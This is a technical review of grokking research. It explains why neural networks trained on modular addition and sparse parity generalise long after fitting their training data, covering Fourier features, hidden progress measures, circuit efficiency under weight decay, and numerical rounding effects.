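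The derivation assumes small weights, an activation function that is smooth near zero, and inputs and answers that are evenly distributed. Under these assumptions, growth depends on the activation's curvature at zero, because the curved part multiplies the two inputs together. Tanh has no curvature there, so networks that use it should generalise poorly, and in the experiments they did. Networks with no nonlinearity also generalised poorly, while squaring and ReLU worked well. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the main derivation doesn't strictly cover it.

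Weight decay acts as a threshold in this theory. A neuron whose starting weights would grow too slowly shrinks to nothing, and the survivors develop a dominant frequency. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80% of the pairs modulo 113, with a tenth of the training answers replaced by random ones:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | fits all the training answers, including the random ones, and fails on the test set |
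| 0.0001 | fits almost all the training answers and generalises |
| 0.0005 | generalises and ignores the random answers |
| 0.001 | doesn't learn |

The simplified gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Wang and colleagues also ran the simplified equations and a real network from the same starting weights, using $p=7$ and 50 neurons. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of those neurons it was the same in both runs. This is well above the one in three expected by chance, but the test was small and doesn't show that the approximation holds until the end of training.

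XOR gave the theory a more demanding test. It compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The shared eigenvectors of the XOR data differ from those for addition and are called Hadamard patterns. Each is a product of some of the number's bits, with each bit written as $+1$ or $-1$. Wang and colleagues predicted that networks trained on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63 would learn these patterns, and many neurons did as test accuracy rose. The theory can therefore predict which features suit a task, as well as explain the waves already found in addition.

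### Can features keep forming when the loss is flat?

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that the gradient can drive feature learning while the training loss hardly moves. Their experiments also showed useful features forming before the network's own output layer could use them.

Their first theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, for primes $p\ge101$ and a specially chosen training set of just under half the pairs. The network classifies every training pair correctly throughout, but with so little confidence that its loss stays within about 0.02 of the loss from guessing. Over the same period, accuracy on unseen pairs rises from zero to 100%, and the share of hidden activity that depends only on $a+b$ rises by almost ten percentage points. In the second theorem, the training set is a random 80% of the pairs, the prime must be sufficiently large, and the level of loss can be any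 positive value. A new output layer fitted to the hidden features is accurate after the first step, but the network itself becomes accurate only at the end.

These results show that a flat loss doesn't rule out feature learning, but they explain little about why the features are waves. In the first theorem, the starting weights already contain neurons that compute the right answers by a small margin. The network generalises when other neurons, which give harmful scores on unseen pairs, decay. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan don't prove that training from random weights reaches such weights, and for $p=101$ the theorem needs more than half a million hidden neurons.

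Their experiments starting from random weights are more realistic, though sensitive to the set-up. With three, four or five hidden layers and $p=31$, at least 38 of 40 runs at each depth met a strict test for generalising while training loss was nearly flat. No runs met it with a modulus of 23, with double the width, or with an ordinary gradient step of fixed length instead of the special update rule for the hidden layers. With the ordinary step, the networks still generalised, but their training loss fell as they did so.

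Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, studied grokking without a neural network. Their recursive feature machine predicts an answer by comparing a new input with the training examples. It then measures which combinations of input variables affect its predictions most, uses them to redefine similarity, and fits the data again. It has no hidden neurons and doesn't use backpropagation.

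According to Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, these machines grok modular arithmetic with a training loss of zero, and their features change gradually before accuracy on unseen pairs rises. Mallinar and colleagues measured how far the features of these machines and of shallow neural networks were from forming a circulant matrix, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Such a matrix is a weighted sum of shifts, so its eigenvectors are the same Fourier waves that Wang and colleagues derived from the data. Because these machines have no neurons and their training loss is already zero, neither competition between frequencies inside a neuron nor a falling training loss can explain why they grok.

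## What does learning sparse parities show about hidden progress?

In modular addition, any frequency can serve as a building block, so training only has to strengthen some of the waves already present in the random starting weights. In sparse parity, however, only one product of bits gives the answer, and the network has to find it among thousands of others. This makes sparse parity a good test of whether training can progress gradually even when it looks like pure guesswork.

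### Why the task gives so little feedback

Finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't help a learner predict the answer, because only the product of all the relevant bits correlates with it. Barak and colleagues relate this to a known limit on learners that see only noisy averages over the data, not individual examples. Gradient descent is roughly such a learner, since a gradient is an average over examples. An average accurate to within $\tau$ can give useful information about only about $1/\tau^2$ of the possible parities. A learner that uses $T$ averages therefore needs $T/\tau^2$ to be at least of the order of $n^k$, which requires either many rough averages or a few very precise ones.

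Other algorithms can, such as Gaussian elimination. It treats each example as a linear equation whose unknowns indicate which bits are relevant, and solves the system in about $n^3$ operations. Neural networks don't seem to do anything like this. Elimination fails when some equations are wrong, but Barak and colleagues trained networks that found the right bits even with 49% of the training answers randomly flipped.

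### The signal in the first gradient

The gradient does contain a weak clue to the relevant bits. Take a single neuron with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$, and let $y$ be the right answer. Barak and colleagues use the loss $-y\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$, which rewards outputs that correlate with the answer. Averaged over all inputs, its gradient for weight $w_i$ is

$$g_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf 1(w\cdot x>0)\,\big],$$

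where $\mathbf 1(w\cdot x>0)$ is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Since $x_i^2=1$, multiplying $y$ by $x_i$ removes bit $i$ from the product if it is there and adds it if it isn't:

$$y\,x_i = \begin{cases}\text{the product of the other } k-1 \text{ relevant bits} & \text{if } i \text{ is relevant,}\\ \text{a product of } k+1 \text{ bits} & \text{if } i \text{ is irrelevant.}\end{cases}$$

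Each entry of the gradient therefore measures how strongly the neuron's on-off pattern correlates with a product of either $k-1$ or $k+1$ bits. These correlations are the Fourier coefficients of the on-off pattern, and the number of bits in the product is the coefficient's degree. Products of bits serve as the Fourier basis here, as sines and cosines do in modular addition. If the coefficients of degree $k-1$ are larger than those of degree $k+1$, the relevant bits have larger gradients than the irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues call this difference between the coefficients a Fourier gap.

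The smallest interesting case has $n=5$ and $k=2$, with bits 1 and 2 relevant and all five weights equal to one. The neuron is on when at least three of the five bits are $+1$, which happens for 16 of the 32 inputs.

- **Relevant bit 1:** multiplying $y$ by $x_1$ leaves $x_2$. Among the 16 inputs that turn the neuron on, $x_2$ is $+1$ in 11 and $-1$ in 5, so $g_1 = -(11-5)/32 = -0.1875$.
- **Irrelevant bit 3:** the product is now $x_1x_2x_3$. It is $+1$ in 7 of the 16 inputs and $-1$ in 9, so $g_3 = -(7-9)/32 = +0.0625$.

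Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, so the first step raises the two relevant weights and lowers the three irrelevant ones by a third as much. The neuron's first gradient separates the relevant bits from the rest, even though one ReLU neuron can't compute the parity.

For a neuron like this with an odd number of bits and an even $k$, a relevant bit's gradient is $(n-k)/(k-1)$ times as large as an irrelevant bit's, but both shrink quickly as $k$ grows. With $n=41$, the gradient on a relevant bit has magnitude 0.063 when $k=2$ and only 0.0016 when $k=4$. To reduce the sampling noise to the size of the gap between the two magnitudes, a learner would have to average over about 130 random examples when $k=2$ and more than 200,000 when $k=4$. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $n^{k-1}$.

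When $k$ is odd, this neuron gives no clue. Flipping every bit switches the neuron on or off but doesn't change the product of an even number of bits, so the correlations of degree $k-1$ and $k+1$ are both zero. A bias, a constant added to the neuron's input, breaks this symmetry. Without biases, some of the networks that Barak and colleagues tried failed on odd $k$.

They also prove that a ReLU network with starting weights of $\pm1$ learns the parity for even $k$. The proof uses batches of more than $n^k$ examples, large enough that the relevant bits stand out after one step. This shows that the signal exists, but doesn't explain why ordinary training with small batches also works.

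### Slow learning without blind guessing

Small batches work in practice. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on fresh random examples of 10 to 30 bits ($n$), two to four of them relevant ($k$), with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, at least 5 of the 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. The number of steps grew as $n^{O(k)}$, with an exponent roughly proportional to $k$. The exponent increased for larger $n$.

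This scaling alone doesn't rule out random guessing, because trying random sets of $k$ bits would also take about $n^k$ attempts. Three other findings are evidence against it. Random guessing sometimes succeeds almost at once, yet in a million training runs none finished much sooner than the typical one. The time to learn also depended mainly on the random starting weights and very little on which examples the network saw. And if each neuron were guessing independently, wider networks should learn far sooner, but beyond a moderate width, extra neurons hardly reduced the time to learn, even in networks with three million neurons.

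The weights show the progress directly. In one network with a single neuron, the relevant weights grew throughout the plateau, and the loss improved only once they were larger than all the irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues propose a progress measure that doesn't require knowing the relevant bits, the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

$$\rho(t) = \max_i \lvert w_i(t)-w_i(0)\rvert .$$

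Random pushes move a weight a distance that grows like $\sqrt t$, while a small but steady push moves it a distance that grows like $t$. The steady push eventually moves the weight farther, and $\rho$ rises faster than it would by chance while the loss is still flat.

Barak and colleagues point out that a rising progress measure is weaker evidence than it looks. A program that tries every set of bits in a fixed order also has such a measure, the number of sets it has tried. A rising $\rho$ therefore rules out guessing without memory, but the Fourier gap calculation is needed to explain why the weights that move are the relevant ones.

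Accuracy stays flat for so long because the growth feeds on itself. Barak and colleagues show this in a simplified network that divides the input into $k$ blocks, each containing one relevant bit. The network computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums together. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient moves only the relevant weights, and each of them grows at a rate equal to the product of the other $k-1$. If they all start at 1, their common value $v$ follows

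$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{k-1}, \qquad\text{so for } k=3,\quad v = \frac{1}{1-t}.$$

The answer becomes visible only when $v$ stands out against the sum of the other bits in its block, which is typically about the square root of the block size. With $k=3$ and blocks of 100 bits, accuracy reaches 51% after roughly 70% of the time needed to learn the task. With blocks of 10,000 bits, it reaches 51% after about 97% of that time.

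Long plateaus are common but not inevitable. In wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the power $k$, the error fell steadily from the start, so the progress wasn't hidden.

### What changes when the training set is fixed

All of these results come from training on fresh examples, so the plateau is not a grokking delay. Barak and colleagues observed grokking in a separate experiment, in which they trained a network with 100 hidden neurons repeatedly on a fixed training set. With a large set, training and test error fell together. With a very small set, the network never generalised. With a set of intermediate size, it fitted the training data first and generalised much later. Stronger weight decay let it generalise from fewer examples, but too much stopped it from learning anything.

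The Fourier gap suggests why a network trained on a fixed set memorises first. With fresh data, an irrelevant bit may look useful by chance in one batch, but the next batch is as likely to push its weight the other way. A fixed set repeats the same chance correlations on every pass. In the example with $n=41$ and $k=4$, chance correlations among 1,000 examples would typically shift each entry of the gradient by about 0.02, more than ten times the true signal of 0.0016. The network can therefore lower its training loss quickly by fitting these correlations.

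Parity doesn't always produce grokking, even with a fixed training set. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports 15 runs with strong weight decay and three relevant bits out of 20, 30 or 40, all of which generalised at the same time as they fitted the training data. The paper's explanation is that a delay requires a memorised solution that the network can reach and that has a much larger weight norm than the general one. Lin and Wang had to screen 508 runs on 50 bits to find 24 with a long plateau followed by a single, steady rise. Their criteria were strict, so many of the rejected runs may have generalised less tidily, but the clean curves in published figures are probably not typical of every set-up.

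### A few neurons take over

Merrill and colleagues looked inside five networks that do grok the task. Each had 1,000 hidden neurons and was trained on parities of 3 bits out of 40. They used the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is the network's output. This loss is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. When the loss is zero on every training example, only weight decay still changes the weights. It shrinks the outputs until some fall below 1 in size, and those examples then produce a gradient again.

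To find the neurons that matter, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, and kept the smallest set that gave all the same answers as the full network. This set was large while the network was memorising and shrank by orders of magnitude as the test loss fell. At the end of training it contained 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two.

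Merrill and colleagues then traced these few neurons back through training. Until shortly before the network generalised, their average norm was about the same as that of the other neurons and of a random group of the same size. Then it grew rapidly while most of the other neurons decayed. The neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly at first and later died out. On the test inputs, the small group alone began to reproduce the full network's answers only at the transition, and from then on the remaining neurons matched those answers less and less well. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense memorising subnetwork and a sparse generalising one. They saw the same pattern with a tenth of the weight decay and with four relevant bits.

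The small group's growth is partly a result of how Merrill and colleagues chose it, because they kept the neurons with the largest incoming weights at the end, and these had to outgrow the rest. The timing of the growth is more informative, because selecting neurons this way doesn't require their growth to coincide with generalisation. Merrill and colleagues think the growth probably causes the takeover, but they didn't test this by changing the norms directly.

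The norms also don't show whether anything useful happens earlier, because a neuron can shift its weight from irrelevant bits to relevant ones without changing its norm. *Two Speeds of Learning* measures the usefulness of the last hidden layer by the smallest number of random combinations of its neurons that can separate the possible answers with flat boundaries. This number fell gradually on several tasks, including parity with the same 40 input bits and 3 relevant bits. Between about 5% and 50% of the fall on test inputs came before test accuracy began to rise. This is some evidence of early progress, although 5% is close to none and each figure is an average over only three runs.

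### What might the six or eight neurons compute?

The numbers 6 and 8 may correspond to a logical formula. We can define parity by listing every case in which the answer is $+1$. For three bits, there are four such cases, one in which all three bits are $+1$ and three in which exactly one is. This list is in disjunctive normal form, which means that "and" joins the conditions within each case and "or" joins the cases.

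A ReLU neuron can detect one combination of input bits. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-x_3-2)$ equals 1 when $x_1=+1$ and $x_2=x_3=-1$, and zero for every other combination. Eight such neurons cover all the combinations of three bits, four with positive output weights and four with negative ones. Merrill and colleagues also found a version with six neurons. It keeps the four detectors for the positive cases and replaces the other four with two broader neurons. These also respond to two of the positive cases, but the detectors have ten times the output weight, so the output for those cases stays positive.

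This match in size is the main evidence for the logical formula, and Merrill and colleagues present the idea as speculation. Confirming it would require checking which combination of bits activates each surviving neuron.

Training never found the smallest solution, the four-neuron formula based on the sum of the relevant bits. Weight decay penalises the size of the weights, not the number of neurons. The eight detectors can use the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm x_1\pm x_2\pm x_3-1)$ with output weights of $\pm\tfrac12$. If each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled to minimise the sum of their squares without changing its contribution to the output, the total is 16 for the eight detectors and 18 for the four-neuron formula. On this comparison, weight decay does not favour the solution with fewer neurons.

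### Can a change to the gradient remove the plateau?

If a weak but steady signal causes the wait, strengthening the weak parts of the gradient should shorten it. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, tested a method that does this. The gradient of the hidden layer is a matrix $G$ with one row for each neuron and one column for each input bit. A standard decomposition writes it as a sum of independent directions with strengths $s_j$, and the method sets every strength to 1:

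$$G = \sum_j s_j\,u_jv_j^{\mathsf T} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \tilde G = \sum_j u_jv_j^{\mathsf T}.$$

Ordinary gradient descent went through a long plateau on parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50, while the modified version generalised on each after a few epochs. The modification had the same effect on modular addition and multiplication.

The method also changes the size of each step, which could speed up learning by itself. Near a perfect fit, the ordinary gradient is tiny, but $\tilde G$ is as large as it was at the start. The paper also tests a simpler method that rescales each column of the gradient to length 1, which keeps the step large without equalising the directions. This was slower than the full method on all three parity tasks, so equalising the directions seems to matter, unless the learning rates favoured the full method.

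The theory behind the method is further from parity, since it describes a linear classifier with two inputs, one of which varies much less than the other. If the weaker input has variance $\varepsilon$ and the starting weights are large, ordinary gradient descent needs about $1/\varepsilon$ steps to get the test examples right, while the number of steps the equalised version needs doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. This shows that unequal speeds can cause a delay, but not that they are the reason parity takes so long, because the classifier has no hidden bits to discover.

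Progress can also stay hidden simply because a strict score misses gains that an ordinary average would show. Ma (2026) found this with a related task in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*. Sixteen transformers read 11 bits and had to output the parity of the first bit, of the first two bits, and so on. The main score counted an input as correct only if every output was right. Twenty epochs before the networks first reached 80% on this score, they averaged 39%, but 89% of their individual outputs were already correct.

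Accuracy on training and unseen inputs rose together, so this isn't grokking. The task is also easier to learn in stages than sparse parity, because a network that has the parity of the first four bits needs only one more bit to get the parity of five. Ma's result does weaken the common assumption about late generalisation that a network keeps the rule once it has learned it. All 16 networks later fell below 50% on the strict score and then recovered at least once.

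### How parity compares with modular addition

Useful features grow according to similar equations in modular addition and sparse parity. In the simplified theory of modular addition, each of a frequency's three amplitudes grows in proportion to the product of the other two. In the simplified parity network with $k=3$, the three relevant weights grow in the same way. In both systems, the values therefore stay small for a long time and then change quickly, though no sudden event triggers the change.

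In modular addition, the random starting weights help determine which frequencies the network will use, and any of several choices gives a correct answer. In parity, every successful network has to depend on the same $k$ bits, so the starting weights can affect only how soon training finds those bits and which neurons compute the parity.

Sparsity also takes different forms in the two tasks. The parity networks came to rely on fewer than 1% of their neurons. The transformer that learned addition modulo 113 used only five frequencies, but most of its 512 hidden neurons each followed one of those five. A small number of active neurons is therefore not a general sign of grokking, and the number of features a network uses is a better basis for comparing the two tasks.

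The largest difference is in what causes the wait. Parity has a long plateau even with an endless supply of fresh examples, so part of the time goes into finding the relevant bits and has nothing to do with memorisation. On a fixed training set, the network also has to overcome the fit it has already made. Gning and Dohmatob study this second part by itself. Their model is

$$f(x) = uv\,x^{(1)} + z^{\mathsf T}w,$$

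where $x^{(1)}$ is the useful feature, $z$ contains irrelevant features that can fit the training data, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are trainable. The model receives the useful feature ready-made and only has to strengthen it against the others. It can describe the competition that Merrill and colleagues observed, but not the search that comes before it.

A measure of hidden progress that works on one task may not work on another. When Lin and Wang applied the weight-movement measure to their checkerboard task, it levelled off early in training, thousands of epochs before the network generalised.

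## Why would a network that fits its training data change circuits?

When networks grok sparse parity or modular addition, a generalising circuit takes over from a memorising one after the networks have fitted their training data. The training data stays the same, and the memorising circuit already gives correct answers on it. Varma and colleagues propose that weight decay drives the change, because the generalising circuit can produce the same scores with smaller weights.

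### Efficiency

If $z_y$ is the right answer's score, the cross-entropy loss on one example is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{c\neq y} e^{-(z_y-z_c)}\Big).$$

Once the network fits its training data, doubling every score widens every gap $z_y-z_c$, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. The training loss therefore pushes the weights to grow, weight decay pushes them to shrink, and training settles where the two balance.

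A circuit's efficiency is the size of the scores it produces for a given weight norm. If two circuits both fit the training data, the more efficient one lowers the loss by more for the same norm, so it should end up stronger. Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions are enough to produce grokking:

1. The network can fit the training data with either a memorising circuit or a generalising one.
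2. The generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one.
3. Training builds the generalising circuit more slowly.

They checked this with a simulation in which each circuit is a fixed table of scores. Training adjusts only the strengths $w_G$ and $w_M$ that multiply the generalising and memorising tables. The tables agree on the training examples, so the training loss depends only on $w_G+w_M$. The weight-decay penalty is proportional to

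$$P_G^2\,w_G^{2/\kappa}+P_M^2\,w_M^{2/\kappa},$$

where $P_G$ and $P_M$ are the norms the two circuits need at strength 1. The exponent comes from ReLU networks with $\kappa$ layers and no biases, in which multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$.

The simulation used $P_G=1$, $P_M=2$ and $\kappa=1.2$. Suppose the two circuits' strengths add up to 9. The penalty is about 156 if all the strength is in the memorising circuit and 39 if it is all in the generalising circuit. The penalty is lowest, at 36, when the generalising circuit has a strength of 8 and the memorising circuit has a strength of 1. The training loss is the same in all three cases. A network that has only memorised can therefore keep lowering its total loss by moving strength to the generalising circuit.

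Varma and colleagues made the generalising circuit slow to learn in their simulation by starting it with a gradient close to zero. It grew noticeably only from about step 2,500, then replaced the memorising circuit, and test loss fell. When both circuits learned at the same speed, training and test loss fell together. When the generalising circuit was the less efficient one, it never grew. Varma and colleagues built all three conditions into the simulation by hand, so it shows that these conditions can produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

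A transformer trained on addition modulo 113 behaved roughly this way. Its weight norm peaked around step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect, and then fell. By step 1,500, the Fourier part of the right answer's score was larger than the rest of the score, and test loss began to fall around step 3,500. But both parts of the score grew between steps 200 and 1,500 while the norm shrank, so the network first got more output from its weights in general, perhaps by shedding useless ones, and switched circuits later.

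### Why the amount of data matters

The theory still has to explain why the generalising circuit should be the more efficient one. If we add an example to the training set, a generalising circuit already answers it correctly and doesn't need to change. A memorising circuit usually gets it wrong, so the network needs extra weight to store the answer. Memorising should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, while the generalising circuit's efficiency stays the same.

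A lookup table probably incurs a smaller weight decay penalty than Fourier multiplication with five training examples, but a larger one with thousands. At some size in between, the two circuits are equally efficient, and Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties equally, so it should affect how fast a network changes circuits but not the critical size. The 40% threshold for embeddings in the toy addition model is different because it depends on whether the data determine the structure at all.

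Varma and colleagues measured the two efficiencies separately. They obtained pure memorisation by training networks on random answers. To obtain pure generalisation, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which Fourier waves supplied more than 95% of the size of the scores. The memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach the same score when the training set was larger, but the generalising networks did not. However, efficiency also varied a lot with the random initialisation, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones, so the critical training set size for a task is a range rather than a single value.

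### Ungrokking

If the balance between circuits depends on the amount of data, a network that has generalised should go back to memorising when most of its training data are removed. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking, and they predicted it before anyone had reported it.

In one experiment, transformers trained on all 12,769 pairs of addition modulo 113, then continued training on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten random seeds for each of seven sizes. With the smallest subsets, training accuracy stayed perfect but accuracy on the other pairs collapsed, although the networks had begun with a circuit that answered every pair correctly. Final test accuracy rose sharply with subset size, from near zero to near 100%, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Nine other tasks, including some on permutations, gave similar results, and on most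 of them the strength of weight decay didn't affect the subset size at which accuracy rose.

The researchers only removed training examples, so this differs from the common case in which a neural network loses an ability because it trains on something new. Weight decay doesn't seem to simply erode the circuit either, because stronger decay should then do more damage, and it didn't. This experiment is the best evidence for the theory, because most other accounts of grokking don't explain why a network would leave a solution that already works on every input.

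### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the theory allows the network either to end up using only one circuit or to keep a mixture and settle at partial test accuracy long after fitting its training data. Varma and colleagues call the second outcome semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 runs, using ten seeds for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples.

At least six runs clearly ended at partial test accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others paused at partial accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs, and then its weight norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that a more efficient version of the generalising circuit had formed during training. They also expect that many of the six would generalise fully with more training, which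 would mean that these runs had not reached their final balance between circuits either.

Six runs out of 200 is weak support, and the result doesn't quite fit the simulation's penalty formula, which gives a stable mixture of circuits only if $\kappa$ is below 2. At 2 or above, only the more efficient circuit remains. If $\kappa$ is the number of layers, even a network with one hidden layer has $\kappa=2$, so lasting partial accuracy suggests that the formula is too simple for real networks.

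The two experiments also give different estimates of the critical size. One semi-grokking run reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with roughly 2,000 examples, but ungrokking runs ended at about 0.7 with only 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on the task, these numbers should match. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits form.

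They also found that, on small datasets, networks that started from a generalising solution ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. Training on the full table had apparently given them a more efficient circuit than training from scratch on little data could produce. If so, the lower figure is closer to the point at which the best available circuits balance, while the higher one also reflects which circuits gradient descent finds.

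Other studies report much higher thresholds. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) found no grokking on modular addition with 25% of the pairs or less, compared with the 12–16% in the semi-grokking runs. But its runs lasted at most 30,000 epochs, while the semi-grokking runs lasted for millions, and the measured threshold depends partly on how long the networks are trained.

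Individual runs near a threshold are also fragile. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) repeatedly trained a transformer with fewer than 12,000 weights and counted how many runs reached 70% test accuracy. Changing the number of processor threads affects only the order of additions, and therefore the rounding, but it changed the outcome in 49 of 300 paired runs. It did not change the overall success rate. Ootani also found sharp data thresholds and linked them to the critical dataset size. On $ab+cd$ modulo 10, none of ten runs succeeded with about 8% of the table, while the same network learned the task almost perfectly with 40%.

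One pattern in these runs doesn't follow from circuit efficiency. With 2,000 examples, all ten runs succeeded modulo 8 but only four modulo 10. More possible answers should make memorisation slightly less efficient, which by itself would lower the critical size. The generalising circuit may become less efficient too, but Ootani didn't measure the efficiency of either circuit.

### Grokking without weight decay

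One objection to explaining grokking by weight decay is that networks can grok without it. The division run that took nearly a million steps used none, and neither did Gromov's networks, whose weight norms rose as they began to generalise. Gromov's networks were trained on squared error, which penalises scores for overshooting their targets and so doesn't reward endless growth. Regularisation made grokking faster and let it happen with less data, but it wasn't necessary.

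With cross-entropy loss, networks without weight decay often stay stuck at memorization, as those of Nanda and colleagues did. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace this partly to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about $10^{-7}$ to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the right answer's score leads by about 16, the wrong answers' total, which the loss formula adds to 1, is below that limit. The computed loss becomes zero, and so does the gradient that would raise the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their runs without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began. The collapse began earlier with less precise arithmetic and smaller training sets.

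Replacing the exponential function in the loss with one that grows linearly for positive scores allowed networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 to grok without weight decay. With the original loss, these networks had been stuck at chance. Their weight norm rose substantially as they grokked, so grokking does not require a falling norm, even in a setting where weight decay had seemed essential.

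The replacement also changes the loss function, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rearranges the calculation so that it gives the ordinary loss accurately. On $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay, test accuracy with the standard calculation reached 61%, then fell to 23% when the scores hit the rounding limit. With the corrected calculation, it rose to 85%. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the correction raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100%. Rounding errors had prevented some of the generalisation that can happen without weight decay, and had also lowered accuracy in runs that used it.

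Prieto and colleagues offer their own explanation of the delay. Once a network fits its training data, scaling up the weights is an easy way to lower the loss, and most of the gradient goes into doing that. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the weight updates and this scaling direction reached 0.9. They removed the component of the gradient $g$ that points along the weights $\theta$:

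$$g_\perp = g-\frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta .$$

With this change, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 perfectly within 400 steps, with no weight decay and no period of memorising first.

This explanation fits well with circuit efficiency, though it looks like an alternative. A step at right angles to the weights barely changes their norm, so the modified network can raise its scores only by producing larger outputs from the same norm, which is what efficiency means. The experiment replaces weight decay with another constraint on the norm.

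### Is a small norm enough?

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested the norm's role more directly in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, using the idea of a lottery ticket, a small part of a network that learns well on its own. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, then removed the smallest 60% of its weights. They reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained again. This time, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

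The ticket also starts with a smaller norm than the full network, but full networks with all their weights scaled down to match that norm generalised much later than the ticket. Pruning the same number of weights before training, with methods that don't use a trained network, gave no improvement over the full network. Neither a small starting norm nor having few weights can explain the ticket's speed, which leaves its structure as the remaining explanation.

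That result rules out the simplest norm-based explanation, that any network with small enough weights generalises promptly. It is much weaker evidence against the theory of Varma and colleagues, which concerns output per unit of norm. The ticket comes from a finished solution, and its pattern of connections follows the periodic pattern in the weights. Giving it to a new network is rather like supplying ready-made circles as embeddings. In the simulation's terms, it gives the generalising circuit a head start, which removes the third condition.

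Minegishi and colleagues also started from a memorising network and learned which weights to remove, without changing the rest. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, compared with 100% for ordinary training with weight decay. They take this as evidence that finding the right structure is sufficient. But removing weights also lowers the norm, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of structure from that of the norm. In a cleaner test, a ticket with 81% of the weights removed generalised perfectly without weight decay. They conclude that weight decay helps a network find a good structure and is unnecessary once the network has it.

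Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained a student network to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher that had already grokked addition modulo 113. The student generalised modulo 107 with only 20% of the pairs, even without weight decay and while its norm grew. The teacher's outputs contain information that the training answers don't, so the experiment shows that a network can generalise below the data threshold with help, but not what would happen in ordinary training.

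However, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five network designs of the same width all grokked when their typical weight had shrunk to 0.022, give or take 15%. A network with one activation function reached that point almost seven times sooner than a network with another. The norm may therefore be a good predictor of when networks with shrinking weights will grok, but shrinking to a particular norm can't be a general requirement, because the networks of Gromov and of Prieto and colleagues generalised while their weights were growing.

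### Can training favour efficient circuits without weight decay?

Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent has a built-in tendency, known as implicit regularisation, that works in the same direction as weight decay. Their combined effect would explain why weaker weight decay lengthens the delay but removing it doesn't always prevent grokking.

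There is a solid theoretical basis for the suggestion. In ReLU networks without biases, gradient descent on cross-entropy continues to increase the normalised margin after the network has fitted its training data:

$$\frac{\min_{\text{examples}}\,(z_y-\max_{c\ne y}z_c)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^{\kappa}} .$$

The normalized margin is the network's margin per unit of weight norm, adjusted for depth, which makes it close to a definition of efficiency for the whole network. It can rise even as the norm grows, so growing weights do not conflict with a preference for efficient circuits.

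The gradient shrinks exponentially as the leads grow, so without weight decay implicit regularisation becomes very slow, and in practice it is not enough on its own. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that grokking with cross-entropy and plain gradient descent would take about $10^{100}$ steps.

Adam can keep changing a network that already fits its training data, because it divides each gradient by its recent size and so takes large steps even when gradients are tiny. Barron and colleagues calculate that, with weight decay, the right answer's lead over the others stops growing at about $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that Adam adds to the divisor. This limit is 18.4 for the usual setting. Without weight decay, they found that the lead kept growing. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) tries to model Adam's bias towards solutions with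 a small maximum weight in a theory of modular addition, by adding a tiny penalty on that maximum to plain gradient descent. This is a reasonable stand-in, but it builds the bias into the loss instead of deriving it from the optimiser.

Another proposed cause, slingshots, has become less convincing. These are repeated spikes in training loss that sometimes occur in networks trained with Adam and no weight decay, and test accuracy jumps at the same time. Some researchers took them for a natural mechanism of grokking. Liu, Cao and colleagues found that computing only the scores and loss in 64-bit arithmetic removes the spikes, so rounding errors cause them. Barron and colleagues' networks reached 85% test accuracy without weight decay or spikes, so generalisation doesn't depend on the spikes.

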